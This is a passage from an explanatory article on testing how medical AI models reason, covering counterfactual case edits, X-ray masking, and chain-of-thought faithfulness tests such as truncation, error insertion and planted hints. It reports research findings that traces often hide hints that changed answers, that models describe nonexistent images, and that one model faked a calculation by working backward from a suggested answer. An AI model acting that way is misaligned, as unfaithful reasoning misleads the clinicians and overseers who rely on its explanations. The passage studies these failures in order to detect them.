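Clinicians can disagree about the expected answer. Surgery often raises D-dimer, so some doctors would skip the blood test and scan her even if her calves were normal. The tester therefore has to state which rule the expected answer is based on, or ask several clinicians and use only the changes for which they agree on the answer.

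### Counting correct and unwarranted changes

Two rates summarise the results over many patients. Both count only pairs in which the model got the original case right:

rate of correct change = pairs in which the model switches to the new correct answer / pairs in which the answer should change

rate of unwarranted change = pairs in which the model switches its answer / pairs in which the answer should stay the same

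A perfect model scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second. Both are needed because a model that never changes its answer also scores 0% on the second, and a model that changes its answer after the slightest edit can score fairly well on the first.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some answers would change even without an edit. *Instability Floors* (2026), which looks for demographic bias in clinical models, therefore compares how often answers change after an edit with how often they change between repeated runs of the same case.

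Suppose a model correctly orders a CT scan for the hip patient in 80% of runs. After any such run, running her unaltered case again has a 20% chance of giving a different answer. An unwarranted-change rate of 20% would therefore not be evidence that an edit had any effect.

*Instability Floors* counts every pair of runs, whether or not the first answer was right, and can miss real effects. If an edit lowers the rate at which the model orders CT from 80% to 70%, an original run and an edited run will disagree 38% of the time. Runs of the same version already disagree 37% of the time on average, so the ten-point drop raises disagreement by only one point. Testers should therefore also compare how often the model orders CT in each version, which shows the full drop.

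### Altered patients on paper

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of altered patients, with 5,383 pairs of original and altered cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair started with a case in which two diseases were almost equally probable. A language model then replaced the findings that pointed to the correct disease with findings that pointed to its rival, and left the rest of the case unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and passed 96.1% of them.

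The main measure is the bias trap rate, which is the share of pairs in which the model gave the altered patient the same diagnosis as the original, counting only pairs whose original case it diagnosed correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 54.3% of the original patients. Among those pairs, it kept the old diagnosis for the altered patient in 51.9%, changed to the correct diagnosis in 29% (15.8% of all pairs), and switched to a third, wrong disease in 19%. Pulmonary embolism was among the diseases with high trap rates in all kinds of model.

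However, a model with a low trap rate may still rarely reach the correct new diagnosis. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a trap rate of 36.7%, far lower than GPT-5's, but it changed to the correct diagnosis only 21% of the time. It dropped the old diagnosis more often than GPT-5 did, but mostly for another wrong one. This also weakens Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are more rigid. Despite its high trap rate, GPT-5 got more pairs completely right than any other model they tested without added software.

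The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive findings. In others, it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away.

Chen and colleagues also built a program that makes Qwen3-32B list the evidence for and against each disease, including expected findings that are absent. The program raised accuracy on the original patients from 40% to 69%, but it raised the rate of correct change only from 29% to 35%, so most of the benefit was in ordinary diagnosis.

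Two features of the test may make the models look worse than they are. Each original patient could almost as easily have had the rival disease, so a model's "correct" first answer may have been partly luck. The pairs also include no irrelevant edits, so the test can't measure how often a model changes its diagnosis when it shouldn't.

Shen and colleagues measured both kinds of change. They took 100 cases based on guidelines that MedGuideX had not trained on and edited each one twice. One edit should change the recommended action and the other should not. The models received the relevant guideline passage along with the patient's details. Shen and colleagues report how often each model got both versions right, which gives these rates:

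| Model | Correct change | Unwarranted change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the starting model | 35 of 66 (53%) | 19 of 66 (29%) |
| The same model, trained on answers written from the guideline text | 41 of 72 (57%) | 20 of 72 (28%) |
| MedGuideX-9B, trained on answers from guideline programs | 51 of 74 (69%) | 15 of 74 (20%) |

MedGuideX did better on both measures. The second result is more surprising, because the recommendation changed for every altered patient in its training data. A model could have learned from them to change its answer after every edit, but MedGuideX's answers became steadier.

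The models' scores differ by only a few cases, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the cases and the correct answers, and if one of those answers is wrong, a model that gave the right one would be marked wrong. The test also provides little evidence of how well the models form a diagnosis, since each was given the rule and only had to apply it.

MedGuideX's training traces were synthetic, and Chen and colleagues do not describe any of their models as trained on clinicians' traces. *ASCENT* (2026) tested a model trained on reasoning that experts had revised, but the test changed the earlier diagnostic impression given to the model without changing the patient's findings.

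### Changes that should alter nothing

Testers can easily mistake a change in medical meaning for an irrelevant change of wording. To avoid this, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) had clinicians judge both versions of each case and kept only the pairs in which the majority verdict stayed the same. Even on those pairs, describing the case in an uncertain tone lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 96.0% to 86.6% on one triage decision.

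The layout of a question can have a larger effect. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling the answer options changed 59.1% of a medical language model's answers. The model chose the first option much more often than that option was correct.

An irrelevant detail can also change a diagnosis indirectly. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) altered notes about skin and rashes in hernia cases, where those notes should not matter. The notes could make a skin disease or allergy seem more likely, and removing them could move a model back towards hernia. A tester who looked only at the final answer might conclude that the model treats a missing rash as evidence for hernia. Comparing the whole differential diagnosis before and after the change would show that the rash had been supporting the skin disease or allergy.

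### Altering or removing the X-ray

CheXthought offers the most direct evidence about models trained on clinicians' traces. Sharma and colleagues tested the copy of Qwen3-VL trained on traces with cursor coordinates, the copy trained on traces alone, the untrained base model and Google's MedGemma 1.5. Only the first two had learned from the clinicians' traces. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Traces and coordinates | Traces alone | Base model | MedGemma 1.5 |
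|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported findings with no image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Still reported a finding after masking | 4 | 6 | 19.6 | 47.4 |
| Recognised a blurred image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Recognised a low-resolution image | 90 | 30 | 62 | 12 |
| Described changes over time correctly, true order | 95 | not tested | not tested | 59 |
| The same, random order | 80 | not tested | not tested | 43 |
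| The same, reversed order | 87 | not tested | not tested | 24 |

The researchers asked each model to interpret a chest X-ray step by step but supplied no X-ray. A clinician would point out that it was missing. Every model, including the two trained on clinicians' reasoning traces, reported abnormal findings every time.

This result is as important as the much better scores for masking, because it shows that a model trained on expert traces can describe an image that does not exist. A plausible reason is that every trace in CheXthought accompanies an X-ray, so the training contains no example of a clinician declining to interpret one. The prompt also implies that an image is present. Developers could add examples with missing images to the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears, but they would never discover the problem if they tested only with real images.

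The researchers masked each finding by covering the part of the image that shows it with black pixels, then counted how often the model still reported it. The two trained copies reported masked findings far less often than the base model, and MedGemma reported them in nearly half of cases. MedGemma's rate is within the range that Gurram and colleagues found when they tested commercial models on images with lesions digitally erased.

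The difference between 4% and 6% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46), so the test does not show that the coordinates helped. It also does not show that clinicians' reasoning caused the improvement over the base model. Sharma and colleagues did not mask images for the copies trained on reports or synthetic traces, and any training on X-rays from the same collection might have had a similar effect.

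Each finding also seems to have been tested on only a few images. The trained copies' rates for each finding are all 0%, 10% or 20%, which would fit about ten images per finding. MedGemma's rates look like sevenths and quarters, such as 71.4% and 75%, so the models may not have been tested on the same images.

A low rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what each model reported before the masking. If a model never detects pneumonia, it can't go on reporting it once the lung is covered. A better measure would be:

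persistence = findings still reported after masking / findings reported before masking

This matters most for the base model, which recognised only 4.3% of abnormal images in the separate accuracy test.

A large black patch is unlike anything in an ordinary X-ray, so a model might stop reporting consolidation because the evidence is hidden or because the strange image disrupts its output. Covering an equally large area elsewhere would help to separate these explanations, since a model that relies on the evidence should still report consolidation. Erasing the lesion and filling the gap with normal-looking tissue, as Gurram and colleagues did, creates a less unusual image but requires realistic editing.

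The model should call the area normal after an erasure, but after masking it should say that it can't assess the area. A model that confidently called the hidden lung clear would be wrong but would still pass Sharma and colleagues' test.

The copy trained on traces and coordinates recognised low-resolution images most often. The copy trained on traces alone recognised only 30% of them, about half as many as the base model, so training on traces did not reliably teach the models to notice poor image quality.

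The high scores need to be compared with how often the model reports poor quality in intact images. CheXthought's template starts with image quality, and 41% of its traces concern images of less than optimal quality. A model trained on these traces could learn to report poor quality regardless of the image, and it would then score 100% on blurred images without detecting the blur.

In the last test, the models received several X-rays from one patient in the true order, in reverse or at random. If the hip patient's consolidation shrank over a week, a model given her images in reverse should describe it as growing. A model that defaults to reporting improvement would still describe it as shrinking.

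The copy trained on traces and coordinates was right in 87% of reversed series, only eight points below its score for the true order. MedGemma's score fell from 59% to 24%. This is good evidence that the trained copy used the images, but it doesn't show why that copy did better than MedGemma, because neither the base model nor the copy trained on traces alone was tested on reversed series.

Findings that stay the same could also inflate the score. CheXthought's traces describe findings as stable about five times as often as better or worse. If the test cases had a similar mix, a model could regularly answer "stable" and be right whatever the order of the X-rays. Separate scores for findings that improved or worsened would show how well the model tracks change.

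### Removing the familiar answer

A tester can also keep the patient's details the same and change the answer options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. The models had to write a chain of thought before answering.

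All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which their developers had trained to reason at length, fell the least.

Bedi and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a model which reasons through the question should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same. Exam questions usually ask for the best available option, and rejecting every option requires more confidence than preferring one. If the hip patient's options were a D-dimer test, antibiotics alone, discharge, or none of these, a doctor might choose the D-dimer test as the nearest thing to a scan. People may also find such questions harder, but the study did not test people. A fall of nine points is therefore weak evidence of pattern matching, but a fall of 38 points is harder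 to explain by the difficulty of rejecting every option, especially after a clinician had checked the questions.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one question, a patient takes a drug that makes bleeding more likely, which suggests a bleed in the brain. But the patient was born without a brain, so a bleed there is impossible. About half of the questions include the option to seek more information. For another question, OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring a patient's blood pressure on the forehead, which is impossible with a blood pressure cuff.

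Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, the physicians averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%, about the same as its overall score. Its mistakes therefore do not simply reflect how hard the questions are for people.

But mARC-QA doesn't include an ordinary version of each question, so we can't tell whether a model would have been right without the misleading pattern. A model may fail because it follows the pattern, lacks the relevant knowledge, or misreads an unusual question. Kim and colleagues tried to limit failures from missing knowledge by using only material that a medical graduate should know.

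Neither paper describes any of its models as trained on clinicians' traces. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of either test on 2026 models. GPT-5's results on the *MedEinst* pairs suggest that rigidity persisted in later models, but they do not establish how the strongest current models would perform.

### Implausible patients and shortcuts that pass

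Changing one finding can make a case inconsistent. If a tester deletes the hip patient's operation, she is still recovering on an orthopaedic ward, but for no stated reason. A model that hesitated over such a case might be responding to the contradiction rather than ignoring the missing operation. Removing every trace of the surgery would fix the inconsistency but would change several details at once.

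Language models introduce errors when they edit cases. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model had to make the smallest realistic change that would make a different answer correct. The paper rejects edits that leave the model's answer unchanged, alter too many details, or assert the new answer without supporting it. To make embolism the leading diagnosis for the hip patient, for example, a model might just state that embolism is now more likely. In *MamaBench* (2026), a test of diagnosis in mothers and children, experts write every pair and change as few details as possible, such as a symptom, a risk factor or the timing of the illness. This gives better cases but limits how many a team can produce.

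Even with plausible patients, a model that relies on a shortcut can respond correctly. A model that orders a CT scan whenever it reads "swollen calf" would switch to a D-dimer test when the tester changed the calves to normal, just as the Wells rule requires. To expose the shortcut, the tester could mention a swollen calf that should not count, such as one the patient's sister once had. This model would then order the scan for a patient whose own calves are normal.

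Changing two findings in combination is a harder test. When the hip patient has both a swollen calf and a recent operation, lowering her heart rate from 108 to 88 takes her score from 6.0 to 4.5, and she still needs the scan. When she has the swollen calf but no recent operation, the same change takes her score from 4.5 to 3.0, and a D-dimer test should come first. A model that used only the calf would order the scan in all four versions, and one that used only heart rate would make the same choice at a given heart rate with or without the operation. To pass, the model would have to combine the findings much as the rule does.

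## Testing whether the diagnosis depends on the written steps

A model that weighs the hip patient's findings correctly may finish doing so before it writes step 1. By then it has processed her whole case description, which may be enough both to settle the diagnosis and, as noted earlier, to produce correct steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a trace does not necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first.

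In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have several internal routes to the same answer, so if one is blocked, it can still reach the answer by another. Many researchers nevertheless treat the reasoning trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 papers on chains of thought and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on that assumption for part of their method or safety case.

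### Five tests

Lanham and colleagues proposed four tests that keep the case the same and change the trace. In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a fifth, which adds a misleading cue to the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it. Applied to the hip patient, the tests look like this:

| Test | What the tester does | If the diagnosis changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
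| Truncation | Cuts the trace after step 2 and asks for the diagnosis | Later steps contributed | The model didn't need them for this patient |
| Clinical error | Rewrites step 4 to describe both calves as normal | The model used the step, or copied from it | The model ignored the step, or corrected it from the case description |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the steps and keeps their meaning | The wording mattered, which is a warning sign | The wording probably carried no hidden information |
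| Filler | Replaces the steps with dots | The content of the steps mattered | The model could manage without it |
| Hint | Adds "a senior doctor suspects pneumonia" to the case | The hint worked, so a complete trace should mention it | The hint had no visible effect, so there is nothing to disclose |

### Cutting the trace short

In a truncation test, the model first writes its full trace and gives its diagnosis. The tester then cuts the trace at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time, and counts how often the answer differs from the original one. The mean mismatch is the average of those rates. Here it is for 100 invented cases:

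| Share of the trace kept | Same diagnosis as with the full trace | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82 | 18% |
| 25% | 88 | 12% |
| 50% | 93 | 7% |
| 75% | 97 | 3% |

mean mismatch = (18 + 12 + 7 + 3) / 4 = 10%

A value this low suggests that most of the text was unnecessary. In 82 cases, the model gave its final diagnosis without any trace. The comparison is with the model's own answer, whether right or wrong, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

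Easy cases produce the same pattern. A capable model, like a doctor, will name textbook pneumonia at once. The low mismatch then shows that the case required little written reasoning, but not what the model would do with a hard one. Lanham and colleagues applied a closely related measure to a 175-billion-parameter model and found 44% on algebra problems but only 2% on easy school science questions, which the model answered with 96% accuracy whether or not it wrote any steps. In a separate experiment on addition, models relied on their steps more when the sums were longer. Capability matters too. On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did.

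One remedy is to leave out the easy cases. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) drops every question that the model answers correctly without a trace, and any where the trace adds little to its confidence in the right answer. A similar restriction greatly changes the invented result. If the 82 cases that needed no trace kept the same diagnosis at every cut, all the later mismatches belong to the other 18 cases, at rates of 12/18, 7/18 and 3/18, which average 41%. So even when the overall mismatch is only 10%, the trace can matter a lot for a minority of patients, who are likely to be the difficult cases.

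Reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces, often continue well after reaching an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five of them produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. In *TRACES* (2026), the correct answer appeared within the first third of the steps on average. The later text therefore seems redundant, but the earlier text may still have been essential. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they were rarely committed to the wrong answer from the start, and something during the reasoning led them to it.

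*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) explains that truncating a trace tests whether its opening part is enough, while deleting a single step tests whether that step is indispensable. If a long trace mentions the hip patient's calf three times, deleting one mention may change nothing even though the model relies on the calf.

In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma 4 on about 10,000 clinical reasoning demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning, and tested it on the 434 cases in MamaBench. In 94 cases the model gave no usable answer, usually because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 3,000 tokens. Yet 75 of those traces already stated a diagnosis, and the model repeated that diagnosis in 67 of them when the software made it finish. In at least one case, though, the model corrected its diagnosis in the extra text,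 from juvenile arthritis to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer.

Adewuyi and colleagues note that they only read what the model had written, whereas a truncation test makes the model answer from a partial trace. Their figures show that the model had usually written the diagnosis before the end of the trace, but not whether the steps before the diagnosis were necessary.

### Inserting a clinical error

Inserting an error into the written steps tests more than removing a step does, because researchers can predict how the answer should change. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, which answered questions about X-rays and other scans. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to change one clinical detail in each model's reasoning, such as whether a finding was present, and to work out which answer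 the edited text implied. They then gave the edited text back to the model as though the model had just written it, and made the model answer immediately.

On yes-or-no and similar questions where the edit should have reversed the answer, LLaVA-Med followed the edited reasoning 73.5% of the time and MedGemma 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the reversals came from the change in clinical content. This is the best evidence so far that a medical model's answer can depend on its written reasoning.

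However, the reasoning was very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. One of LLaVA-Med's traces says that the heart appears enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, changing that sentence is almost the same as changing the answer. The experiment shows that these models use the text immediately before their answer, but it doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on each step of a five-step argument.

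The models also followed edits about whether a finding was present more often (86.0% and 74.3%) than edits that swapped left and right (17.2% and 47.4%). The left–right rates are rough because they come from only 29 and 38 edits. Still, a model that writes "left" in its reasoning but ignores it when answering would be worrying, since doctors can operate on the wrong side.

How the tester presents the edited text can reverse the test's conclusion. LLaVA-Med followed the same text only 33.3% of the time when the prompt presented it as outside evidence, and 16.0% of the time when the prompt labeled it "your own earlier finding" and gave no instruction to trust it. Presenting the text as outside evidence made much less difference for MedGemma, which followed it 55.9% of the time. A tester who pastes an altered trace into a new prompt is therefore measuring how readily the model accepts a claim,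 which may differ from how much it uses its own reasoning.

One problem with any test of this kind is that a model may copy the last conclusion it reads. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models often did this when someone inserted a plausible but wrong final value. For the hip patient, changing step 5 to "embolism is excluded" would mostly test copying, so a tester learns more by changing step 4 and letting the model draw the conclusion.

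The other problem is that a good model should sometimes resist the error. The patient's case description still records a swollen calf. A model that reads "both calves are normal" in its trace, checks the description and keeps embolism on the list has behaved well, even though its answer would count as independent of the step. To tell whether the model corrected the error or just ignored the step, the tester can let it continue writing and see whether it points out the contradiction. But Barez and colleagues describe models that fix mistakes without saying so, for example by calculating one side of a triangle as 16 and later using the correct value of 13. Similarly, a diagnostic model might add up the Wells score as 3.0 in its trace and then order a CT scan as if it had written 6.0, reaching the right answer even though that answer could not have come from the written sum.

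### Medical models whose traces seem not to matter

The largest medical study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reached a much more negative conclusion. The researchers tested 14 language models on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. They cut reasoning traces in half, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, swapped neighbouring steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Nine of the models also answered the questions without writing any reasoning, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points.

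HuatuoGPT-o1, one of the 14 models, was trained on medical reasoning traces. Damaging its own traces raised its accuracy from 55% to 56%. On 93% of questions, it kept its original answer after at least one of the cuts to its trace. This measure is lenient because one of the cuts left three-quarters of the trace in place, and keeping the answer after that cut alone was enough to count.

The design could also miss real dependence on the written steps. After each edit, the model still had the question and continued from the damaged trace, so it could work out the missing step again. Bhowal and colleagues required an immediate answer, which prevented the model from writing out the step again and may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Accuracy can also miss changes that cancel out. If damaging the traces turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, 20 diagnoses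 would change but accuracy would stay the same.

The lack of benefit from writing steps also does not prove that the models ignored them. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy on a set of logic questions by only one point, yet those questions had the second-highest mismatch of their eight tasks. The steps influenced the answers without improving them much. The results of Xu, Gao and colleagues make it likely that these models could answer most exam questions without their traces. They don't show whether the same models would need a trace for an open-ended case like the hip patient's, because exam questions supply the possible answers.

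Nobody appears to have published a truncation or error-insertion test on a model trained on clinicians' own traces. HuatuoGPT-o1 doesn't qualify because a language model wrote its training traces. The copies of Qwen3-VL that Sharma and colleagues trained for CheXthought would suit such a test well. If, on the same difficult X-rays, the copy trained on clinicians' dictation had a higher mismatch than the copy trained on GPT 5.2's traces, that would be the first direct evidence that training on expert traces makes a model's diagnosis depend more on its written steps.

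### Rewording and filler

Paraphrasing a trace tests whether it helps through its exact wording rather than its meaning. A model could learn to encode useful information in its choice of words that readers would not notice. Lanham and colleagues had a second model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy barely changed. Paraphrases also serve as a control for the error test. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's answer could change because the text is odd. If a harmless rewording changes few answers, odd text is a less likely explanation for the changes seen in the error test, although a clinical error can be odd in ways that a paraphrase is not.

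Testers can replace the written steps with filler to check whether the model benefits just from having more text to process before it answers. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy over having no reasoning, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of writing steps. Testers can't assume that this result holds for current models, because Claude Opus 4.5, as described earlier, does better on some problems after writing filler. If dots helped a diagnostic model as much as its written steps did, the benefit would not depend on what the steps said.

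### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position on new questions. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

Later studies mostly state the hint openly and count how often the trace mentions it:

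disclosure rate = traces that mention the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

The rate at which reasoning traces acknowledge a hint should be calculated only over cases where the hint changed the answer, because otherwise the model has no influence to disclose. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, using hints such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The paper reports that an earlier study found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

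DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% this time, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The scoring method alone can change the result considerably, as a second method of judging the same traces gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Comparisons between models within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

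Hints that resemble social pressure were among the least often disclosed. The professor's opinion was acknowledged in 53.9% of cases and a claim about the model's own previous answer in 35.5%, compared with 79.4% for a stolen answer key. Hospital notes often contain the first two kinds of hint. For example, a referral letter may say that the consultant suspects pneumonia, and the record may contain an earlier diagnosis.

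A product that shows clinicians only the final explanation could hide an influence that the full trace would reveal. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested how hints affected three commercial models' answers to 100 medical exam questions. When the prompt named a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' almost never did. Without hints, all three models answered at least 86% of the questions correctly, so the hint caused most of these errors.

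In the same study, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the material in the exam question that a reasoning step referred to, then ran the model again. This tests how the answer responds to the patient's findings, as in the preceding section, rather than whether it depends on the written steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* nevertheless cites the study as finding that only about 10% of reasoning steps are individually causal. The study also reports that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. For ChatGPT-5, the correction rate is based on the eight questions it had originally got wrong.

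A trace that doesn't disclose a hint has left out something important, but the rest of the trace may still have contributed to the diagnosis. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues this by replacing traces that failed the hint test with dots. If the answer then changes, the trace was contributing even though it never mentioned the hint. Disclosing the hint also doesn't prove that the other steps mattered. A model could write "the consultant suspects pneumonia, and I agree" and then add four sentences about the patient's lungs that had no effect on the diagnosis.

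### Models that must go through the findings

Developers can avoid some of this detective work by building a model that has no way round its stated findings. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues split prediction into two stages:

findings = g(image)

diagnosis = f(findings)

The second stage never receives the image. In Koh and colleagues' medical experiment, the first stage scored ten findings on knee X-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second stage used only those scores to grade the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale, and was about as accurate as an ordinary model with direct access to the image. When the researchers replaced two of the predicted findings with the values that radiologists had recorded, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

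A clinician could use a model like this to correct a finding and see how the diagnosis changes. If the model had scored the hip patient's calf as normal, her doctor could change that entry and see the probability of embolism rise. Editing a language model's chain of thought doesn't guarantee such an effect, because the model can still use the case description. However, someone has to list the findings in advance, and if the calf were left off the list, it could not affect the diagnosis.

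Information beyond the named findings can still leak into the second stage, as Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021. The scores are usually probabilities, and their exact values can carry this extra information. Suppose the first stage gives consolidation a score of 0.93 on images from a portable scanner and 0.91 on similar images from a fixed one. The second stage could learn to infer the type of scanner from that difference and use it as a shortcut to predict pneumonia. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes most of the extra information, but it also discards uncertainty about faint findings. Training the second stage separately, on findings that clinicians have recorded, also gives partial protection.

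Even a bottleneck without leaks guarantees only that the diagnosis depends on a score labelled "consolidation". The model might base that score on signs of which scanner took the image. In 2021, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found that a model's scores did not necessarily rely on the parts of the image where the named features were.

More recent medical versions focus on choosing the findings well. For SkinCon (2022), dermatologists labelled 3,230 photographs of skin disease with 48 clinical features. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024), Yue Yang and colleagues used a language model to draw up the list of findings from medical textbooks and research papers. Their models for chest X-rays and skin photographs performed much better than ordinary ones when a misleading pattern in the training data, such as a link between disease and hospital, no longer held in the test data. Restricting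 a model to clinical findings can reduce its use of shortcuts, though it doesn't eliminate them.

### Changing the regions a pathology model sees

In Pathology-o3, the system built on the Pathology-CoT recordings, the vision-language model receives magnified views of only the regions that the detector selects. Wang and colleagues tested how those regions affect the diagnosis by changing their order and number.

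At least for this search task, reversing or shuffling the order of the regions barely changed performance, but limiting their number did. The system found more of the cancers as it inspected more regions, and its precision remained high.

The task itself explains much of this. A lymph node is positive if any region contains cancer, so the order in which the regions are examined doesn't change the answer. Examining more regions also gives more chances to find the tumour. If each region had an independent 40% chance of revealing it, examining one region would catch 40% of cancers, three would catch 78% and five would catch 92%. In the hip patient's diagnosis, however, how much the consolidation counts depends on what the doctor finds in her leg.

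The experiment does not test whether the diagnosis depends on the written reasons. Removing a region removes both its image and the description the model would have written about it, so the missing image alone could explain the drop in performance. To test the text, Wang and colleagues could keep every image and change one description, for example from "no tumour cells" to "a cluster of tumour cells", before the model makes its diagnosis.

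### Clinicians also justify diagnoses afterwards

One objection is that these tests hold models to a standard that doctors do not meet. Radiologists can spot an abnormality at a glance and write the explanation later, and people often don't recognize what influenced them, as with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. If explanations written after the fact are acceptable from people, it seems unfair to reject them from software.

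The reply is correct that a late justification can still be a good one, because its value as an argument doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. Xu, Gao and colleagues call a trace "decorative" when it does not drive the answer, but they accept that it may still help a reader check the answer. If a model writes that the hip patient's calf is swollen and that pneumonia doesn't explain this, her doctor can examine the calf and judge the argument.

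The comparison fails when someone uses the trace to decide how far to trust the model with other patients. Hospitals don't rely on a doctor's own account to make that decision about the doctor. They use examinations, second opinions and records of how earlier patients fared, and colleagues can ask the doctor what would have changed the diagnosis. A model's trace needs the same kind of outside support, because checking its claims against the patient can miss the real cause of the model's answer. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because the X-ray came from a portable scanner, but its trace cites consolidation on the image. The patient's doctor finds the consolidation where the trace places it, but can't tell from this check that the diagnosis depended on the scanner.

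## Examining the model's internal computation

If a model diagnoses pneumonia because the image came from a portable scanner but cites consolidation, the real cause is in the numbers it computes between reading the case and writing the answer, which researchers call activations. At every token, each layer computes new activations from those of the previous layer.

Examining activations could reveal two kinds of mismatch between a model's computation and its written trace. The model may carry out a clinical step without writing it, for instance by taking the hip patient's calf into account but writing only "exclude embolism". It may also write a step that it doesn't carry out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found an example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose language model. They gave it a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person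 had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model can't work out this cosine directly, but it wrote what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. Internally, it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5.

### Reading a signal and changing it

Researchers can read a model's activations or change them. One way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a fact about the patient from the activations at one layer:

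probability that the calf is swollen = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from other patients, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains. The hip patient's notes mention her calf, so a probe would probably detect the swelling even in a model that diagnosed her from the X-ray alone. A failed probe is also inconclusive. *MedProb* (2026) applied probes to medical vision-language models and found that the probes did worse than ordinary prompting on questions that require combining several visible features into one clinical judgement.

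To test whether a diagnosis depends on an internal signal, researchers suppress the signal, or replace it with the one from a different patient, and check whether the diagnosis changes. This intervention is necessary because an internal signal, like a written step, can accompany a diagnosis without contributing to it. If the diagnosis changes when researchers suppress the signal for "swollen calf" but leave the case description alone, the model was using that signal.

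### CheXthought's comparison of human and model maps

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a model's output. Sharma and colleagues used one such method, Grad-CAM, to test whether training a model on radiologists' cursor marks made it use the marked areas.

A layer that processes images contains many channels, each a grid of numbers that responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, which is how much the score for a finding would rise if the channel's values rose slightly. It then adds the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

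map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

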